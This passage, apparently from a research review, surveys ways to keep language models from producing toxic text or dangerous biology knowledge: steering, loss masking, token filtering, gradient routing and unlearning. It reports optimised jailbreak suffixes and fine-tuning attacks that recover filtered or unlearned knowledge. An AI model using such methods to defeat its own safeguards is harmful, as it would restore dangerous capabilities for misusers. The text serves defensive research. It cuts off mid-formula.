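The same might happen with toxicity. In a model trained on little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with directions for more common concepts, so pushing against it would damage the model's other abilities. A model trained on a lot of toxic text may keep toxicity more separate, which would make it easier to suppress without that damage.

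Li and colleagues suppressed it by steering, which changes the activations while the model is writing and leaves the weights alone. They first fitted a linear probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, to see how well each head's activations separated toxic from harmless text. They picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. Then, as the model wrote, they shifted the activations h of those heads at every token, in outline by

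h′ = h − αv,

where v points towards toxicity and α sets the strength of the push (4 for weak, 8 for medium and 12 for strong).

Training on data that was 25% 4chan raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). But it produced more heads with very accurate probes, and steering uses those heads.

The table compares models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. Loss is the average −log p on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means steering has damaged the model's language more.

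| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

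Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic. With steering it became the less toxic of the two at every strength. The lowest scores are misleading, however, because the same push damaged the 4chan model more. Its loss of 3.23 under strong steering corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, up from 14. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.)

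Comparing models with similar loss is fairer. On Toxigen, the 4chan model under weak steering had both lower toxicity and lower loss than the clean model under strong steering, so it has a real advantage there. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text, the advantage almost disappears. The 4chan model under medium steering scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model under strong steering scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88.

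Results from ordinary training methods are in some ways more useful to a developer who doesn't want to intervene in activations. Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences between answers. After DPO, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.67 for the clean model and 13.02 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data, with almost the same loss. Fine-tuning on good answers alone produced a much smaller difference, 28.00 against 25.78. When the models were steered, toxicity on Toxigen began to rise again above 10% 4chan data.

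The researchers also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, adding strings of characters that a program had optimised to get past refusals. Strong steering cut the attacks' success rate from about 80% to 46% in the clean model and 38.5% in the 4chan model. The two models differed by only 15 requests, which could be chance.

Probe accuracy may not be the best way to choose heads. *CausalDetox* (2026) found that switching off the 12 heads with the most accurate probes in Llama 3 8B made the output 3.1% more toxic, and switching off the top 36 nearly doubled perplexity. Switching off the 36 heads with the largest estimated causal role in toxic output instead cut toxicity by 16.4% and left perplexity close to normal. Switching a head off is cruder than steering it, but the result fits the idea that some parts of a model register toxicity without doing much to produce it.

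Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data writes more toxic text than one trained on clean data. Steering therefore suits the moderation company better than a developer who publishes weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

### Loss masking and unlikelihood loss

The 4chan models learned to write toxic text because ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every token it reads. Wang and colleagues' method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), changes the reward for selected tokens.

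A classifier first gives every token xᵢ in a document a label lᵢ, which is 1 if the token is risky to generate and 0 if it isn't. Training then minimises

L = −Σ [ lᵢ · f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) · log pᵢ ],

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token xᵢ after reading everything before it. For a safe token only the second term counts, and this is the ordinary penalty. For a risky token only f counts, and Wang and colleagues try two versions of it. In loss masking f is 0, so the model reads the token but receives no training to predict it. In the unlikelihood version f is log(1 − pᵢ), so the model pays a penalty for making the token likely.

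| Treatment of a risky token | Penalty | When p = 0.2 | When p = 0.9 | Effect on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −log p | 1.61 | 0.11 | Raises it |
| Masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | None directly |
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | 0.22 | 2.30 | Lowers it |

Suppose a forum thread contains a risky passage, an insult about immigrants, followed by a safe reply, "What a horrible thing to say about people who just moved here." The model has to use the meaning of the insult to predict "horrible". When training corrects a poor prediction, the correction also reaches the activations at the insulting words, because the model used those words to make the prediction. Under masking, training therefore shapes those activations only to help predict the safe text that follows. If the developer had filtered out the insult, the reply would have had nothing to refer to.

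Masking stops training the model to predict the risky tokens, but it doesn't remove any existing ability, so a model that could write insults beforehand may still be able to. The unlikelihood penalty actively lowers the probability of those tokens. Its slope with respect to a token's raw score, the number that the model converts into a probability, is p, the token's probability. The penalty therefore has a strong effect on likely tokens, which weakens as they become less likely.

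### The test on toxic Reddit posts

Wang and colleagues tested the method on OLMo 1B, whose original training text had gone through a toxicity filter. Starting from the second-to-last saved version of the model, they repeated the final stretch of pretraining, about 4 billion tokens, but replaced some of the documents with Reddit posts that had failed the filter. These posts made up roughly 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total.

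Most of that text isn't very toxic, because a few sentences can make a post fail the filter. A sentence-level classifier found 97 million of the tokens in harmless sentences, 81 million in possibly toxic ones and only 34 million in definitely toxic ones. The researchers compared five models and trained each except the control three times. The perplexities in the table are for new, harmless Reddit text.

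| Model | Harmless sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit only | Standard | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Standard | Standard | Standard | 17.41 |
| Masked | Standard | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Standard | Standard | Penalised | 17.91 |

Wang and colleagues measured production by having each model complete 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the results with Perspective API. They measured recognition by using the linear probe on online comments. The toxic baseline wrote by far the most toxic text. The control wrote the least but was the worst at recognising it. Both SLUNG models recognised toxic text better than the toxic baseline and wrote much less of it. The scores appear in a graph without exact figures, so it is hard to say how much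 a working moderator would gain.

The model that read only harmless Reddit sentences was no better at recognising toxicity than the control, so the improvement came from reading toxic text, not from getting used to how people write on Reddit. It is less clear why the SLUNG models recognise toxicity better than a model trained on every token. One possibility is that their activations at toxic words don't also have to help predict the next toxic word.

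The unlikelihood penalty raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text compared with the other models trained on Reddit, apparently because it pushed the model away from the forum's whole style. Labelling mistakes also do more harm with the penalty than with masking, because penalising a harmless sentence trains the model to avoid normal language, whereas masking it only loses a little training signal. For this reason, the researchers penalised only definitely toxic sentences and trained the model normally on borderline ones. Perplexity on the original kind of training text stayed at about 10.8 with every method.

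In smaller runs of 1 billion tokens, with between 20 million and 320 million tokens of toxic Reddit posts, the results favoured masking as the amount of toxic text grew. The masked model kept getting better at recognising toxic language, and its toxic output rose much less than the toxic baseline's. Its output still became more toxic, so masking only partly prevents a model from learning to write the toxic language it reads. The classifier probably misses some toxic sentences, and a model can also pick up a hostile tone from the harmless text around an insult.

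After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on 150,000 instruction-following examples, the SLUNG models still offered the best combinations of high recognition and low toxicity, although recognition had improved in the other models too.

### The test on invented authors

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested masking on a narrower kind of content. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors the model could not have known about beforehand. They trained on the answers only and labelled the authors' names as risky. They wanted the model to give facts about an author without ever writing the name, much as a developer might want a model to discuss a copyrighted book without reproducing it.

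| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, no extra training | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Standard training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Both SLUNG models learned a good deal about the authors and nearly stopped naming them, often writing "he" or "she" instead. But they gave about a fifth to a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model with standard training. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers checked its judgements against their own for only 15 answers.

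In the first row of the table, the untrained model used names in more than half its answers because it copied them from the questions. A low score therefore means that a model avoided a name it had just been given. This is good evidence about the model's habits, but weaker evidence about whether it can still produce the names. A stricter test would describe an author and ask for the name, or tell the model to repeat the name from the question. The difference between habit and ability also matters for hate speech, since a model that seldom writes slurs on its own may still write one when a user supplies it and asks for more.

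### How far SLUNG's results carry

The evidence for SLUNG comes from one model with about a billion weights. In the toxicity test, Wang and colleagues used SLUNG only for the last stretch of pretraining. They would like to see it applied from the start, and they leave resistance to jailbreaks for later work. They did not test whether a little fine-tuning on hateful posts would restore the ability to write toxic language. There is some reason to expect that it would, because a SLUNG model already represents toxic language in detail and mainly lacks the training to produce it.

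Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly at a larger scale, though later work tests parts of the idea. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two versions of a model with 120 billion weights, both trained on text containing a special marker. For one version, the researchers masked the loss on the marker, so the model learned to react to it but not to write it. After further training on risky advice, that version behaved much more safely than the other when the marker was absent, and it kept slightly more of its general ability. The reason is still poorly understood, according to the paper. A single marker is far simpler than hate speech, which takes many forms, so the result supports masking as a training tool more than SLUNG as a way to build a moderator.

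The choice of tokens to mask also matters. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a method that selects tokens individually with a simple rule that masks the first five tokens of every answer. That rule often hid the words that contained the answer. SLUNG's sentence-level labels have a similar weakness. If someone quotes a slur in order to condemn it, the classifier may mark the whole sentence as risky, and the model then isn't trained to write the condemnation. A classifier that overrates the toxicity of text about minorities would cause the same problem as in filtering, though masking at least lets the model read the text.

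A close relative of the unlikelihood version has had broader tests, but mostly of production. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, don't rely on a classifier to judge how toxic a training sentence looks. They estimate how much training on each token would make a model more likely to produce known examples of toxic text, subtract the same estimate for harmless text, and select up to 2% of the tokens on that basis, along with their immediate neighbours. This can catch text that looks innocent but teaches bad habits. Training then minimises

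L = −Σ log p (over ordinary tokens) + λ · Σ log p (over selected tokens),

with λ set to 1. A selected token with a probability of 0.2 contributes −1.61, and the total keeps falling as that probability approaches zero. The slope with respect to the token's raw score is 1 − p, so this penalty pushes hardest on tokens the model already avoids, the opposite of the unlikelihood loss.

Coalson and colleagues trained several models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, repeated four times. Given 25 tries per prompt, an ordinary Pythia model with a billion weights wrote something toxic for 59% of prompts. Filtering lowered this to 36%, even with the deleted text replaced to keep the amount the same. Their penalty lowered it to 6.5% but raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2, while filtering left perplexity about the same. Applying the penalty in later fine-tuning, on models with up to 12 billion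 weights, raised perplexity less, by at most 6.5%. A company that starts from somebody else's pretrained model could therefore use it.

They then looked for the direction in the model's activations that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. Adding this direction made the ordinary model's output more toxic. In the model trained with the penalty, adding it changed nothing, but subtracting it produced toxic output for every prompt. The penalised model seems to have learned to use its internal representation of toxicity to suppress toxic output. That is encouraging for recognition, because a model must register toxicity in some form to hold back from it, but the model could still produce toxic text.

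It is still unknown whether such a model could do a moderator's job. A good probe score isn't enough to show that it could, because a moderator also has to state a verdict in words, name the rule that a post breaks, and cope with sarcasm, quotation and new slang. Before choosing masking over a moderate filter, the company would need to train a model with each method and have both label the same real posts.

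## Dangerous knowledge: filtering it out and still refusing

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that models could still recognise a subject that had been filtered out of their training data, though they were worse at telling its branches apart. Filtering out toxic text, by contrast, tends to make a model worse at recognising it. If the same were true of dangerous knowledge, a model trained without the relevant biology would be unable to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, but it also couldn't reliably tell when someone was asking.

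They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show real skill at dangerous tasks. They wanted to remove the models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of neighbouring subjects, especially biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, virology and immunology as medicine, but not public health, psychology or non-medical genetics. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

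### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Suppose a page about a village's history contains the sentence "The mill closed in 1849 after cholera killed the owner", and a classifier marks "cholera" as medical. Rathi and Radford compared three ways to handle such cases.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | The whole page, or none of it | Every token on the pages that remain |
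| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every token except "cholera" |
| Token removal | The sentence with a placeholder for "cholera" | Every token except "cholera" |

As in SLUNG, loss masking leaves the medical words in the input, so the model can still use them to predict the rest of the text. Token removal replaces those words with placeholders.

Medical knowledge is spread thinly across the web, so document filtering removes a lot of harmless text and still lets some medicine through. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical, and about 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering preserved more of the model's biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

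### How the tokens get their labels

Nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One language model described each feature of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 features.

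A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one medical feature, so the method can mark all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running Gemma over the entire training set would cost too much, so the researchers used the labels to train a cheaper classifier. It is a linear probe on two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. It needs context from both sides because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. On web pages its F1 score was 0.894. (F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that get flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1.)

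When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a lower threshold, which catches more medical text but also discards more harmless text. Losing that harmless text hurt larger models less. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

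### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford express the loss of medical knowledge as a compute slowdown. They measure the loss on medical papers of a model trained on filtered text with an amount of compute C₁. They then use a series of unfiltered models to estimate the compute C₂ that would have been enough to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

C₁ ÷ C₂.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal, and it grew with model size under both methods. In these experiments, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, because larger models also train on more text. The model with 1.8 billion weights therefore did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights after document filtering, and one with about 22 million after token removal. The last figure is smaller than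 any of the filtered models, so its exact value depends on the small-model end of the curve, but the difference between the methods is very large.

A high loss on medical text doesn't prove that a model lacks medical knowledge, especially after masking, which leaves the model untrained on the tokens used to measure the loss. The researchers therefore also tested their largest models on two sets of multiple-choice questions from Indian and American medical exams, and all the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

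They also trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people often search for. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers and rated those of the token-filtered models 10 to 20 times less correct than those of the unfiltered model. Document filtering reduced correctness less. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model gave the correct cause, contaminated food. The document-filtered model's answer also mentioned food but named the wrong germs, and the masked model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

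These answers are useless to someone who wants to misuse medical knowledge, but they could mislead a patient. A developer who removes a subject therefore still needs the model to recognise questions about it and decline to answer.

### Recognising and refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford tested recognition by training a linear probe on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from non-medical ones. Probes on the filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on the unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The filtered models could still represent whether a text was medical, even though they had never learned to predict medical text and, in the case of token removal, their training data had contained hardly any.

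They then tested whether the largest models could act on this. They fine-tuned each one to refuse health questions in a single sentence and to answer ordinary instructions as usual, then tried it on new examples of both. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary instructions. The masked model refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as medical questions, so it would score close to 0 on the selectivity scale that Lee and colleagues used for hazardous biology, where 0 means refusing both equally often.

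The doubled refusal rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the medical questions for its rate to double. A developer would normally train a model to refuse far more reliably than that, and token removal might make less difference after more thorough training.

The document-filtered model's over-refusal may also have more to do with writing refusals than with recognising medicine. When the researchers trained the models to signal a refusal with one special token instead of a sentence, this model refused few ordinary instructions and was only slightly behind the unfiltered model on medical questions. Token removal had a clear lead with both refusal formats, so that result is more secure.

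The ordinary instructions were also an easy test, because the researchers had removed medical questions and did not add harmless questions that are hard to tell from dangerous ones. A developer would want to know whether the model also refuses questions about plant biology or the history of vaccination.

### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models are distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model trained with token removal has hardly ever seen a word like "thrombus", so refusal training only has to teach it to refuse when such words appear. This wouldn't work for toxic language, because even a model trained on filtered text has seen most of the words in a hateful post, just not used hatefully.

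If this is right, the token-filtered models should struggle to tell one branch of medicine from another, because the words of both are unfamiliar. The researchers tested this with probes on their smallest models (61 million weights), using papers on neurology and infectious disease. All the models were about equally good at telling either branch from non-medical text, but the token-filtered models were much worse at telling the two branches apart than the unfiltered or document-filtered model.

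The idea also fits some of the toxicity results. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the strictest filter reduced recognition most on deliberately difficult hate speech, where single words are presumably least helpful. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, since moderate toxicity filters also caused only a slight loss, reducing average recognition by less than 2%.

But familiarity doesn't explain everything. The document-filtered model had seen less medical text than the unfiltered model and more than the token-removal model, so its refusals should have fallen between theirs. Instead, it was the worst of the three in both versions of the refusal test. Many health questions also use everyday words. The model that interpreted a cold as a lack of heat had learned the word "cold" in its other sense, just as a model might have learned every word in a hateful post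 and still not recognise the hatred. Rathi and Radford don't report whether the models refused fewer questions of this kind, as they should have if familiarity is the main cue.

The comparison also mixes a difference in subject with a difference in filtering method. Longpre and colleagues filtered whole documents, and document filtering gave poor refusals in medicine as well. The harm to recognition might therefore come partly from deleting whole documents and not only from the nature of toxic language. To find out, someone would need to apply document filtering, masking and token removal to both subjects in the same models, and test recognition in the same way.

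The difficulty of telling branches apart matters to a developer whether or not the explanation is right. Noticing that a question is about virology takes less knowledge than telling a question about vaccine production from one about making a virus more contagious. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology might manage only the first, and would then have to refuse the whole subject or let some dangerous questions through. It couldn't answer those usefully, but it would also be of little use to vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford themselves say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use subjects.

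### The price of letting a model read the text

Rathi and Radford also measured how well the models resisted relearning, by counting the tokens of medical papers needed to fine-tune them until their loss matched that of the unfiltered model. For comparison, they used RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's activations on forget-set text.

In the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. At first, RMU had looked by far the strongest, with a loss on medical text of 10.73, about three times that of token removal. Most of that difference vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning.

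Masking and token removal exclude exactly the same tokens from the training objective, but masking still lets the model read them, so comparing the two shows the effect of reading the text. Undoing token removal took more than four times as many tokens as undoing masking. A masked model probably learns something about what the medical words mean, so someone who fine-tunes it later has less to teach.

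Reading the text improved recognition of toxic language, which may justify this drawback for a company that keeps its weights private. In medicine, the masked model refused no better than the unfiltered one. These results favour token removal for a developer who plans to publish the weights, but nobody has tested refusals under either method on genuinely dangerous subjects.

### Filtered models and dangerous text in the prompt

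The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues came closer to real dangerous knowledge and used larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers filtered whole documents in up to two stages. The first stage flagged documents containing at least two of about 6,000 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on dual-use biology. In the optional second stage, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

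Their strong filter skipped the second stage and removed about 8% of documents from the main part of training and 9% from the final part. The weak filter used the classifier in the final part, where it removed about 5%. Neither filter noticeably harmed general abilities in the main tests, although O'Brien and colleagues mention slight losses of general knowledge from the strong filter in a separate account of the work.

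"Deep Ignorance" measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. It therefore added two stricter versions of the test. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second hid the list of options and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance.

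Adversarial fine-tuning on dual-use biology papers raised the filtered models' scores, though not to the level of the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. This often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

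To see what filtered models do with dangerous text in a prompt, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

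This is a weakness in a model with a search tool, though the person using it could often run the same search. It is also promising for moderation, because it means the model can still follow a technical text in a subject it was not trained on. But the researchers did not test whether the model can judge if an abstract is dangerous, which is harder than finding an answer in it.

Circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking work well together as long as nobody changes the weights. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company that runs its own model could train it without the dangerous knowledge and give trusted users a searchable database of that knowledge.

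Their models weren't trained to follow instructions, so the experiments can't show whether filtering helps or harms refusals. So far, most of the evidence on refusing questions about a filtered-out subject comes from medicine.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter that catches more hazardous documents usually removes more harmless ones too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. The paper proposes training on dangerous text but confining what the model learns from it to a few weights, which the developer later deletes.

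The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which describes a test on a model with 700 million weights. The researchers chose 20 tokens related to virology and directed what the model learned from them into a small part of its first eight layers. After they deleted that part and briefly retrained the model on virology, its loss was still 0.182 higher on dual-use biology papers but only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. The effect persisted when they left the 20 tokens out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

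Shilov and colleagues refine this into selective gradient masking. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of its 4,096 other internal units. Training then treats text in three ways:

- On text labelled as dangerous, the model uses all its weights, but training changes only the ones set aside.
- On some of the text labelled as harmless, the weights set aside are zero, so the model learns to do without them.
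- On all other text, training proceeds normally.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The method can also work when the classifier misses some dangerous text. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage was lower in larger models.

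They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They compared it with models trained on filtered text. A weak filter deleted biology articles, and a strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. A high figure is good for biology and bad for other subjects, and a negative figure means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

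| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

In Rathi and Radford's terms, 95% is a 20-fold slowdown and 99% is a 100-fold slowdown. Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. But it reduced general knowledge somewhat, while the filtered models improved in general knowledge because they spent the same amount of training on more general text.

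Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, so it's unclear whether their model could recognise a biology question or refuse one. They expect it to share the filtered models' weakness when dangerous text appears in the prompt. But the same training run produces a version with the knowledge and a version without it, so a company could perhaps use the full version as a guard model that recognises harmful content for the other.

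The standard settings don't suit that plan because the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. With looser settings, the penalty was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, so a developer has to give up some thoroughness to get a capable full version.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to large, already trained models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, they copy the eight experts that the model uses most for dangerous text relative to ordinary text. They then train the model further to steer dangerous text towards the copies and ordinary text away from them. Finally, they delete the copies and use a light round of RMU to target the dangerous knowledge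 that remains.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of data without life-science material. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Original | RMU before | RMU after | REX before | REX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

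Putting the deleted experts back into the Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so the knowledge was in them. The deletion and clean-up also reduced general knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score, for example, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, and more than half of the loss was in biology and health.

The comparison after fine-tuning isn't entirely fair to the RMU models. Jin and colleagues reattached the removable experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb any dangerous knowledge that returned, while the RMU models had no equivalent. The figures show that a developer can continue to train its own model without undoing the removal, but not what would happen if someone else fine-tuned the published version, which no longer has those experts.

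### How much fine-tuning undoes each method

Three of the studies measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring a model's loss on the removed subject back to that of an unfiltered model. The third, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), repeated the medical experiment with models of up to a billion weights and added a new method. This method filters out medical documents and then, after every 50 steps of normal training, takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the filtered-out documents. The ascent steps make the model worse at predicting medical text, while normal training teaches it to predict everything else.

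The table gives the results for the largest models in each study.

| Method | Rathi and Radford, relative to RMU | Shilov and colleagues, million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi, million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 13 | 0.15 (on a filtered model) |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 85 (weak), 92 (strict) | 0.10 |
| Loss masking | 3 | – | – |
| Token removal | 13 | – | 0.23 |
| Gradient masking | – | 92 | – |
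| Filtering plus gradient ascent | – | – | 2.09 |

Filtering resisted relearning better than RMU in both studies that compared them directly. Undoing document filtering took about seven times as many tokens as undoing RMU in the study that used Wikipedia, but 1.5 times as many in Rathi and Radford's, which used web pages. One likely reason for the gap is that Wikipedia articles are sorted by subject, so deleting the biology articles removes most of the biology, whereas medicine is scattered across web pages. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so their figure shows only that RMU adds a little to filtering.

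Adding gradient ascent made relearning about 20 times slower than document filtering alone did. This advantage was smaller in smaller models, which suggests that the method improves with scale. The method also damaged the model's knowledge of biology somewhat more than document filtering did. Its advantage over token removal was less certain, because on medical exam questions, unlike medical papers, the two methods were equal after longer fine-tuning.

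Glarou and Jaggi did not test whether their models could recognise or refuse medical questions. Training that pushes a model away from medical text might damage the model's signal that a text is medical. It might instead make that signal clear, as seems to have happened with toxic text when Coalson and colleagues penalised toxic tokens.

The amounts are also small in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. Their most resistant model caught up after only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining total. The models of O'Brien and colleagues were still behind after 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of theirs, but their progress was measured on exam questions. Matching another model's loss on medical papers is probably easier, because a model can lower its loss a lot just by learning how such papers are written.

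O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good text to train on, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. Creating the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000, and material on real weapons would be harder to obtain. This obstacle gives much more protection to subjects with little published text than to medicine, where an attacker can download millions of papers.

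## Unlearning after training, and what it does to recognition

Filtering only helps developers who train a model from scratch. A company that starts from someone else's finished model, or that discovers a dangerous ability after training, has to change the existing weights.

Unlearning can harm recognition in two ways. It may erase the model's internal signal that a text is harmful, or it may leave that signal in place but disrupt the layers that use it, so that the model can't state that the text is harmful. Few studies of unlearning test either outcome directly, so one has to infer much about the effect on recognition from how each method works and from its side effects.

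### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training reduces the penalty −log p on each token, and gradient ascent increases it on the forget set. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, combine it with ordinary training on a retain set by minimising

L = λ · log p(forget text) + (1 − λ) · (−log p(retain text)),

where both terms are averages over examples and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At each step, the software takes a few passages from each set, computes L and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

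The forgetting term has no lower limit. Cutting a passage's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces L by as much as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001, so training can go on damaging the model long after it has stopped producing the text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, replaces the term with

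(2 ÷ β) · log(1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the passage and β is a constant. This can't fall below zero, and the push fades as p drops. If β is 0.1 and every token in a 50-token passage has become about a third as likely as before, the push has fallen to about 1% of its initial strength.

Neither version specifically protects knowledge that lies close to the forget set. *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Llama 2 model that had unlearned bomb-making. When asked what potassium nitrate is used for, the model could no longer name specific uses, while the original had listed nine. This matters for recognition too, because a model that doesn't know the ordinary uses of a chemical is badly placed to judge whether a question about it is suspicious.

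### RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the test questions that many later studies use. They wanted to reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects to a novice's level. The model should keep its knowledge of general biology but lose expert virology, which should also leave it unable to give instructions for a weapon. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

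*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the RMU objective as

L = ‖h(forget) − c · u‖² + β · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²,

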